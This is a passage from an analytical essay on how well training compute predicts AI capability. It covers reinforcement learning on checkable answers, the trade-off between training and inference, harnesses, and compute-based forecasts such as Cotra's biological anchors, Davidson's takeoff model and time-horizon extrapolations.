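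It is less certain that the student keeps the teacher's full breadth. Busbridge and colleagues measured average loss on ordinary web text, and two models with the same average can differ on rare material. The common order of learning that Liu and colleagues found is a reason to expect a good student to have the usual simple skills, but it gives no evidence about skills that most models acquire late or only from specialised data.

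*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, the extreme case of a model that is efficient but narrow. It has about 7 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama 3 8B, and solves puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. In ARC-AGI, the solver must infer the rule behind a few coloured grids. The model stores a draft answer and a separate set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. The same network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and then repeats the process. Reusing the network gives it the effect of a much deeper one without adding parameters.

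The tiny model solved 45 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model released the same year, scored 37 and 5 per cent. Grok 4 did better than both, with 67 and 16 per cent. After training on about 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and rearranged copies of them, a version of the tiny model solved 87 per cent of a very difficult Sudoku test set. Several large language models solved none of the puzzles in that set.

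Each of these results came from a separate training run for one kind of puzzle. For ARC-AGI, the training data included the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, and the network learned a separate code for each puzzle. The network cannot read a question in English or explain its answer, and the version that solves Sudoku cannot solve mazes. Its scores are strong evidence that some difficult reasoning problems need very little training compute. But they are a poor basis for estimating how much compute a general model needs, because a general model must also handle unrelated tasks such as translation.

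## Compute spent after pre-training and when a model is used

For most of the models discussed so far, training compute figures in practice count pre-training. This made little difference until about September 2024. Most language models before then used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, combined with long reasoning before each answer, could raise scores with much less compute than further pre-training. They also gave models tools, such as web search and programs that run code. A training compute total gives too little weight to reinforcement learning and leaves out the reasoning and tools that models use when answering.

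### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score what the model writes. A program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. It then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

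Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets 4 right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each reward, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 attempts are right, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which usually takes a lot of pre-training.

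OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent result. Epoch AI compares the high-effort version of o1 with GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 50 per cent on MATH Level 5, while o1 scored 77 and 95 per cent. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added less than 10 per cent to GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. In an older fit by Epoch, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 10 per cent more compute would add half a point, and a gain of 29 points would take about 260 times as much compute. Part of o1's gain came from its longer reasoning before each answer, and the comparison doesn't separate that from the effect of training.

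DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1. Epoch notes that its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that this reinforcement learning used 20 per cent as much compute as the base model's pre-training, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 3.75 per cent.

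*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own report, gives 512 Nvidia H800 chips running for about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues use almost the same number, so their percentage implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pre-training. If Epoch's figure is also right, the chips did more than five times as much arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning as during pre-training. That is unlikely, because chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text one token at a time, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

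### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how success rates rise with reinforcement learning compute. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the rate before any, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. M is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for the best recipe. At that value, tripling compute from M raises the success rate from 50 to 90 per cent of the possible gain, and tripling it again adds only 9 percentage points.

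Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the success rate at 100,000 chip-hours in the same run. But the ceiling varied with the training recipe. Doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, but slowed early progress. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings and fell behind later. So an outsider who knows only how much compute a developer spent on reinforcement learning can't use another developer's curve to estimate the gain.

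Pre-training also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. A larger model from the Llama 4 family outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to study both stages under controlled conditions. A model's pre-training loss predicted how well it did after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more tokens improved faster.

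### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the second view as prominent. On this view, the pre-trained model can already produce successful reasoning, but only rarely, and reinforcement learning makes it common. The main evidence for this view is that pre-trained models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem.

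In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this happens on some tests but not others. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows how many test problems Qwen solved at least once, before and after this training. BoxNet is a reasoning task that the original model rarely solves.

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
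|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 33% | 90% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% | 24% | 77% | 83% |
| BoxNet | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the changes in the last two columns each amount to two problems. The BoxNet gain is larger, but it doesn't prove that the model acquired a new ability. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If training raises p from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance of success within 1,024 attempts rises from 10 to 64 per cent, even though the model could solve the problem before training.

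Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that Qwen used before and after training on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts. On one coding question, the original model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a method is new, since a method that the original model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.

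At the scale of these experiments, the results fit the explanation that a model changes how often it uses methods it already has at least as well as the explanation that it learns new ones. If the same is true of larger runs, pre-training compute still limits what a model can eventually do, even when most of the visible improvement comes later. The distinction matters less to a user, because a correct solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use unless the user can recognise it.

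### Transfer to untrained tasks

Compute spent on reinforcement learning is evidence of general ability only if the gains extend beyond the tasks used in training. Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do and found mixed results.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
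| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After training on the same mathematics problems, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on only four. Some of the changes may reflect the format of the answers. For example, Qwen's score on CoQA, which tests answering questions in conversation, rose from 12 to 54 per cent, and training on mathematics probably did not improve its reading that much. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems, Qwen's programming scores improved further, but its scores on using tools and following instructions fell slightly more.

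Fine-tuning Qwen on mathematics solutions written by a larger model raised its AIME 2024 score to 63 per cent, well above the result from reinforcement learning, but harmed its other abilities more. Its score for following instructions fell from 66 to 22 per cent, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29 to 19. A developer can use a little compute to make a model much better at one thing but worse at others.

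Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to predict the gains by step 350, which took nearly twice the compute to reach. The predictions were accurate in mathematics but less accurate in coding and planning. These models were small and trained on one or two subjects, whereas leading developers train on a wider range of tasks, which may transfer better. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model as broadly as a FLOP of pre-training on general text.

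### When the larger run produces the weaker model

Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to keep up that pace.

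Epoch thinks this happened because reasoning methods made post-training a better investment than pre-training. It estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, but warns that the figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. For example, it supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new methods would then have matched its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

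OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or spent much more on post-training a smaller model. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good problems for reinforcement learning take time to collect, and Anthropic's models were ahead in coding.

tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's eight Llama 3 models of 2024 to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, did about as well as that trend predicted, or better, so its results do not show that pre-training had stopped working.

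On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scores 126.2, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 took about five months and was larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which took nearly two years. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so ranking models by training compute would wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5.

The mistake would extend beyond this pair. Epoch reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown more than 50-fold over the period.

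Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary. A developer can triple post-training compute at little extra cost while it is 1 per cent of the total, but tripling it becomes expensive once post-training costs as much as pre-training. Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would go from 1 per cent of the total to matching pre-training in about ten months. Epoch therefore predicted that the next main GPT model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

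The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, but only seven of the earlier ones. The non-reasoning trend therefore ends in February 2025, and nobody knows how fast such models would have improved after that. The timing alone does not prove that reasoning methods caused the faster rise, but growth in the best models' training compute is a poor explanation, at least for the first year, because that growth was unusually slow.

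### Exchanging training for inference

A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer uses about 41 times as much compute as it would if it gave the answer immediately. Its training compute is the same either way, so the same model can get a range of scores, depending on how long it reasons and how many attempts it gets.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much inference compute reinforcement learning can replace. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen solved 32.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems in at least one of four attempts. Afterwards, it solved 33.5 per cent in a single attempt. Four attempts before training also roughly matched one attempt after it on AIME 2025, MATH500 and BoxNet. On these tests, the training improved results about as much as a fourfold increase in inference compute would. On CodeContests, a set of programming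 problems, it improved them only about as much as a twofold increase would.

The training run had 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at 512 problems, which makes about 1.6 million attempts. With N parameters, writing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token and training on it takes another 6N, or 8N in total. Someone who skips the training and makes three extra attempts at each question instead uses 3 × 2N, or 6N. If all attempts are equally long, the training pays for itself after:

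1.64 million × 8N / 6N = about 2.2 million questions

A user with fewer than 2.2 million questions would need less compute in total by using the original model and making four attempts at each. A popular service might pass that number in a day, so its developer has good reason to train. If the trained model writes longer answers, as reasoning models often do, it takes more questions to break even.

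The exchange works only when someone can tell which of the four answers is right. A program can often check code or a formal proof, but finding the good one among four business plans means reading them all, which few people would want to do. The rate of exchange also changes with the number of attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 90 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, more than the trained model solved with the same number.

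### Tools and harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, runs the tools it calls, and controls how much of the earlier work it can see. Epoch gives the example of o3, a successor to o1, which does much better with tools. Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude a far more capable programming assistant by connecting it to tools and databases. Training compute doesn't measure either improvement.

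Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a test of long computer tasks when its harness keeps only its latest steps in view, and 90 per cent when the harness also keeps a summary of the earlier steps.

The 30-point difference in this example cannot come from training compute, because the model is the same. Someone comparing models from different developers would want scores from a single harness that favours none of them. Someone who wants to know what the model can do in software designed for it would care more about the higher score. Each score measures the model and harness together, but a curve of score against training compute can show only one score per model.

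### Counting every stage

Defenders of compute as a proxy can reply that people have counted too little of the compute in these cases. The best example is GPT-5, which is a better model than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, once experiments are included, because projections put the company's spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

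A full count would have to cover much more than Epoch's usual total, which simply adds pre-training and post-training together.

| Use of compute | In the usual total | Difficulty in counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | yes | Developers of closed models often don't publish it |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | Outsiders rarely know how many attempts the model made |
| Reward models | no | One reward model can help train several others |
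| Synthetic text and teacher models | no | Several models can share the cost |
| Experiments | no | They contribute to many models, and some fail |
| Reasoning and tools in use | no | The amount differs between users and questions |

Reward models score other models' answers during reinforcement learning, which is useful when a simple program cannot. A developer may generate millions of answers to train one. Epoch notes that OpenAI's researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to such models and a "universal verifier".

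Even with complete records, simply adding up the compute would not be enough, because the same amount has different effects at different stages. In Epoch's illustration, switching to the new methods for $2 million of post-training had the same effect as spending $180 million more on pre-training. Giving each stage a fixed weight would not solve the problem either, because the gains from reinforcement learning level off as its compute grows (Khatri and colleagues) and depend on the earlier pre-training (Shen and colleagues).

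A useful measure of total compute would therefore need a formula for ability with separate terms for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, fitted to experiments that vary each one independently. Khatri and colleagues describe scaling laws that combine pre-training compute, model size and reinforcement learning data as a natural next step. The formula would also have to state which tasks it covers, because training on mathematics can improve planning in one model and harm it in another.

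Including experiments would also make a wasteful developer's model appear more capable than an efficient developer's, because a failed experiment adds to the total without necessarily improving the model. The experimental compute could be divided among a company's models, but no obvious rule would reflect how much each model benefited. A complete count might be a good measure of a company's resources, and so help predict which companies are likely to build the best models, but it would be much less useful for judging which of two models from the same company is better.

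## How forecasters turn compute into predictions of general ability

Forecasters who want to know when AI will be able to do most human work cannot extrapolate from models that already do it, because none exist. Many of them use compute instead. They project the training compute of the largest runs, multiply it by the expected gains in efficiency to get effective compute, and assume that general ability will arrive at some particular amount. The number of years until then is:

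t = log(R / C) / log(h × g)

R is the compute that general ability would require with today's methods, and C is the compute used in today's largest training run. Each year, compute grows by a factor of h and methods improve by a factor of g. Forecasters can estimate h and g from past trends, but estimating R requires a theory of how compute turns into ability.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces compute-based forecasting to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who started from the number of operations the human brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, both expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. More recent forecasts estimate the compute needed to train such an AI rather than to run it.

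### Comparing models with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that became the best-known forecast of this kind. She tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the six "biological anchors" she used to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods.

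| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much compute as a brain uses from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
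| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent of her probability to the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. She considered her largest source of uncertainty to be the horizon, which is the amount of experience a model needs before it's clear whether a change to its parameters helped. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run research projects might have to finish a project first.

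For the years after 2025, she assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest runs would double every two years. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

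The main objection is that the brain may be a poor guide to how much compute an artificial system needs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected new kinds of method to make the calculation irrelevant. The post replies that this has not happened so far. It adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the forecast.

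The Chinchilla results exposed another weakness in Cotra's method. She had set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, then used Kaplan's scaling law to work out how much data it needed. Under Chinchilla's law, a model of that size needs more data, so her method gave a later date. But the discovery also let developers reach any given loss with less compute, and commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) asked why a gain in efficiency should make the forecast later. The date moves back only because her method fixes the model's size instead of its performance.

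In that update Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help automate everything else. She also thought such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short-horizon training more plausible. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her January forecasts of that year's progress in software engineering already seemed much too cautious.

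### The same forecast with faster growth

The largest error in the 2020 report was its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed about 30 per cent a year, while a later estimate was 200 per cent, or a tripling each year. She relied mainly on the AlexNet study and then assumed slower progress than it found. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

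A simplified version of her forecast shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts in 2020 with GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times as large. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and reaches the anchor in 11 / log₁₀ 12, or 10.2, years. If methods improve sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and reaches the anchor in 8.0 years.

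| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 12-fold (methods 3-fold) | 24-fold (methods 6-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2031 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2028 | 2026 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Evolution | 2064 | 2036 | 2033 |

With the medium-horizon anchor, the growth rate Cotra assumed for after 2025 gives a date close to her median. Raising that rate to 12-fold a year brings the date forward by about 17 years, while increasing progress in methods from threefold to sixfold a year brings it forward by only two more years. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, and growth covers that difference in 33 years at the slowest rate but in less than ten at the fastest.

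The lifetime anchor's dates in the last two columns have already passed without transformative AI. Either that anchor is too low or effective compute has grown more slowly since 2020 than those columns assume. A forecaster who adopts the faster rates should therefore give less weight to anchors that developers have already reached, which moves the overall forecast later again.

### Automating one task after another

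Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's method in his 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Cotra had treated general ability as a single threshold, but Davidson assumed that abilities improve continuously with more training compute, so AI can automate a growing share of the economy's tasks. He also modelled how partly automated research would speed up progress in hardware and methods.

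Davidson estimated that full automation would need about 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute. He also estimated that going from AI that can do 1 per cent of tasks to AI that can do 20 per cent takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that going from 20 to 100 per cent takes another four. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, going from 20 to 100 per cent would take ten years. But Davidson's model included help from AI and rising investment, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, it predicted about three years.

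The weak point is the estimated gap between partial and full automation. Davidson based the estimate on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, but nobody has seen AI cross the gap. A hundredfold error would move the date of full automation by about five years if growth is 2.5-fold a year, or two years if it is 12-fold, not counting any help from AI.

In *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025), John Crox revised the model, replacing the old growth rate with Epoch's figures of about 12-fold a year. He estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research, and that the best of them had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He then added the rest of Davidson's gap and got a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below the original.

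The faster growth alone moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox's central scenario was 2027 to 2028, but his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

He admits that the 2.5 per cent is hard to support with evidence, but lowering it to 1 per cent would raise the requirement only to about 5 × 10³² FLOP, a delay of less than five months at 12-fold annual growth. A larger problem is that he measured the starting point in AI research but predicted the automation of the whole economy. AI research is mostly done on computers, and much of it is easy to check, so AI could be further along there than in most other work.

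### Text that an expert can't tell from a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to avoid the comparison with the brain by deriving the compute requirement from scaling laws. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach. A model with no reducible loss would give the same probabilities to text as the people who write it, so nobody could tell its writing from theirs. As the reducible loss falls, a judge has to read more text to tell the difference. The forecaster chooses how much text the model should be able to write before a judge can distinguish it from a person's, then calculates the compute needed to reach the corresponding loss.

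The corrected Chinchilla constants are enough for a rough estimate. On average, each token shifts the natural logarithm of an ideal judge's odds by about the reducible loss. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs a total shift of ln 100, or about 4.6. A model trained with Gopher's compute has a reducible loss of about 0.16, so this takes 4.6 / 0.16, or about 29 tokens. To escape detection for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, the model would need a reducible loss about 350 times lower. Reducible loss shrinks with training compute C as C^(−0.178), so reaching that level would take about 10³⁸ FLOP.

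Real judges are less perceptive than ideal ones. If a human expert needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge to reach the same certainty, the requirement falls to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. This guess about human judges changes the estimate by more than five orders of magnitude, or about five years if compute grows 12-fold a year. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 methods, and an upper bound of 10⁴⁰. All these figures assume that the scaling law holds far beyond the training runs that have tested it.

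*Now this is forecasting* explains the method's key assumption, that a model is as competent as a person if its output is indistinguishable from that person's. This could fail for research, because a paper leaves out most of the failed attempts behind it, and readers often can't tell whether its results are true without repeating the experiments. A model might learn to write papers that convince experts without being able to make the discoveries. A model can also be much better than people and still be easy to tell apart from them, so Barnett and Besiroglu present the method as a way to find an upper bound on the compute required, not a prediction of how developers will build such models.

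Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turns the method into an interactive forecast, but warns that the results are not its authors' overall views. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch's growth rates with those of forecasters in the XPT, a tournament on risks to humanity. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the forecasters themselves gave that less than a 20 per cent chance. They evidently doubted the link between compute and ability as well as how fast compute would grow. By contrast, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2043.

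### Release date as a predictor

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether compute is the best basis even for short-term forecasts. They collected 38 models' scores on six benchmarks and chose several past dates to forecast from. For each date, they fitted a method to the older models and used it to predict how the best newer ones would score.

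Some methods predicted scores directly from release date or from pre-training compute, adjusted for the balance of parameters and data. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, then used that to predict the score. This measure was either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

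| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute was slightly better for direct predictions, but release date was better in both two-step methods. The sample of frontier models was small, and some test periods lasted only two months, so these small differences are weak evidence that either predictor is better. A separate test covered all the newer models, including those behind the frontier, and used each model's actual compute or release date to predict its scores. The error was 10.2 points for compute and 14.6 for release date. Compute probably did better here because developers release weak models alongside strong ones, so models with similar release dates can have different scores.

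Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release date and Chatbot Arena rating. This was only the second most accurate method, but both figures were public for almost every frontier model, while developers no longer published training compute for most of them. They predicted that in January 2026 models would solve 54 per cent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness, and 87 per cent with the best available harness. The harness already made a large difference at the time of the forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems with their own simple harness and 62 per cent with the best public one.

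Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the best published results at the end of that year. The higher forecast was therefore about six points too high. Anthropic used its own harness, so its result doesn't directly test the lower forecast, but the 27-point gap suggests that forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, because they had fitted the forecasts almost entirely to older kinds of model.

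### Why the calendar works, and when it should fail

If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then ability rises by the same amount every year. Forecasters can then use the date as a proxy for the things that make models more capable, and predict ability without measuring compute, methods or spending separately.

Extending a line through past scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, has given both accurate and inaccurate predictions. A line through o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) rises by about 15 points a year and predicts a top score of 162 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162, though the close match was partly luck because the score is uncertain by about three points either way. A line through GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) rises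 by only 3 points a year and predicts 136 for the same month, because it did not account for the later arrival of reasoning models. A forecaster who relied on training compute would also have had trouble, since GPT-5 probably used less of it than GPT-4.5.

A date trend should also fail if compute growth slows. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year while methods keep improving threefold. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year instead of 12-fold, and ability rises 28 per cent more slowly. The slowdown would be greater if developing better methods depends on compute for experiments.

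Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that they do. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their equation for progress in methods is:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of methods and E is the compute used for experiments. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If experiments and training each keep a fixed share of a developer's compute, and the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total compute.

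In the earlier example, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold halves its rate on a logarithmic scale. The improvement in methods would then fall from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, and ability would rise 50 per cent more slowly instead of 28 per cent.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using time horizons estimated mostly from benchmark scores. Once they allowed for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation, and 95 per cent when they adjusted for how developers divided the compute. They did not consider this decisive, because the evidence came from only two families and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.

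One forecast uses OpenAI's reported spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that models will reach a 50 per cent time horizon of one month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would without the slowdown. If the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

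Other forecasters also expect compute growth to slow. In *Takeoff Speeds Update*, Crox expects that compute can keep growing at its current pace only until around 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability are about four years away if the horizon doubles every 170 days. Its author has little confidence in extending the trend that far, partly because compute growth will probably slow towards the end of that period.

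The result depends on leaving out researchers' labour. If AI systems took over much of the research, methods could improve faster even as compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out such a "software-only singularity". Progress has also sped up before without a matching rise in compute growth, as METR found at Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten notes an earlier bend in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A compute slowdown would remove one source of progress, but these cases give reason to doubt that progress must slow in exact proportion.

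### Forecasts that start from coding and revenue

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, still uses effective compute but no longer uses the human brain to estimate how much is needed. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

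The group first set the required effective compute by extending METR's time-horizon trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group therefore added two other anchors, coding speed-up and revenue, and combined all three in a weighted forecast.

Coding speed-up, which gets the most weight, is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. A simple version of the method assumes that the speed-up u minus one doubles at a constant rate. If an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of v and the doubling time is d, the wait is:

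t = d × log₂((v − 1) / (u − 1))

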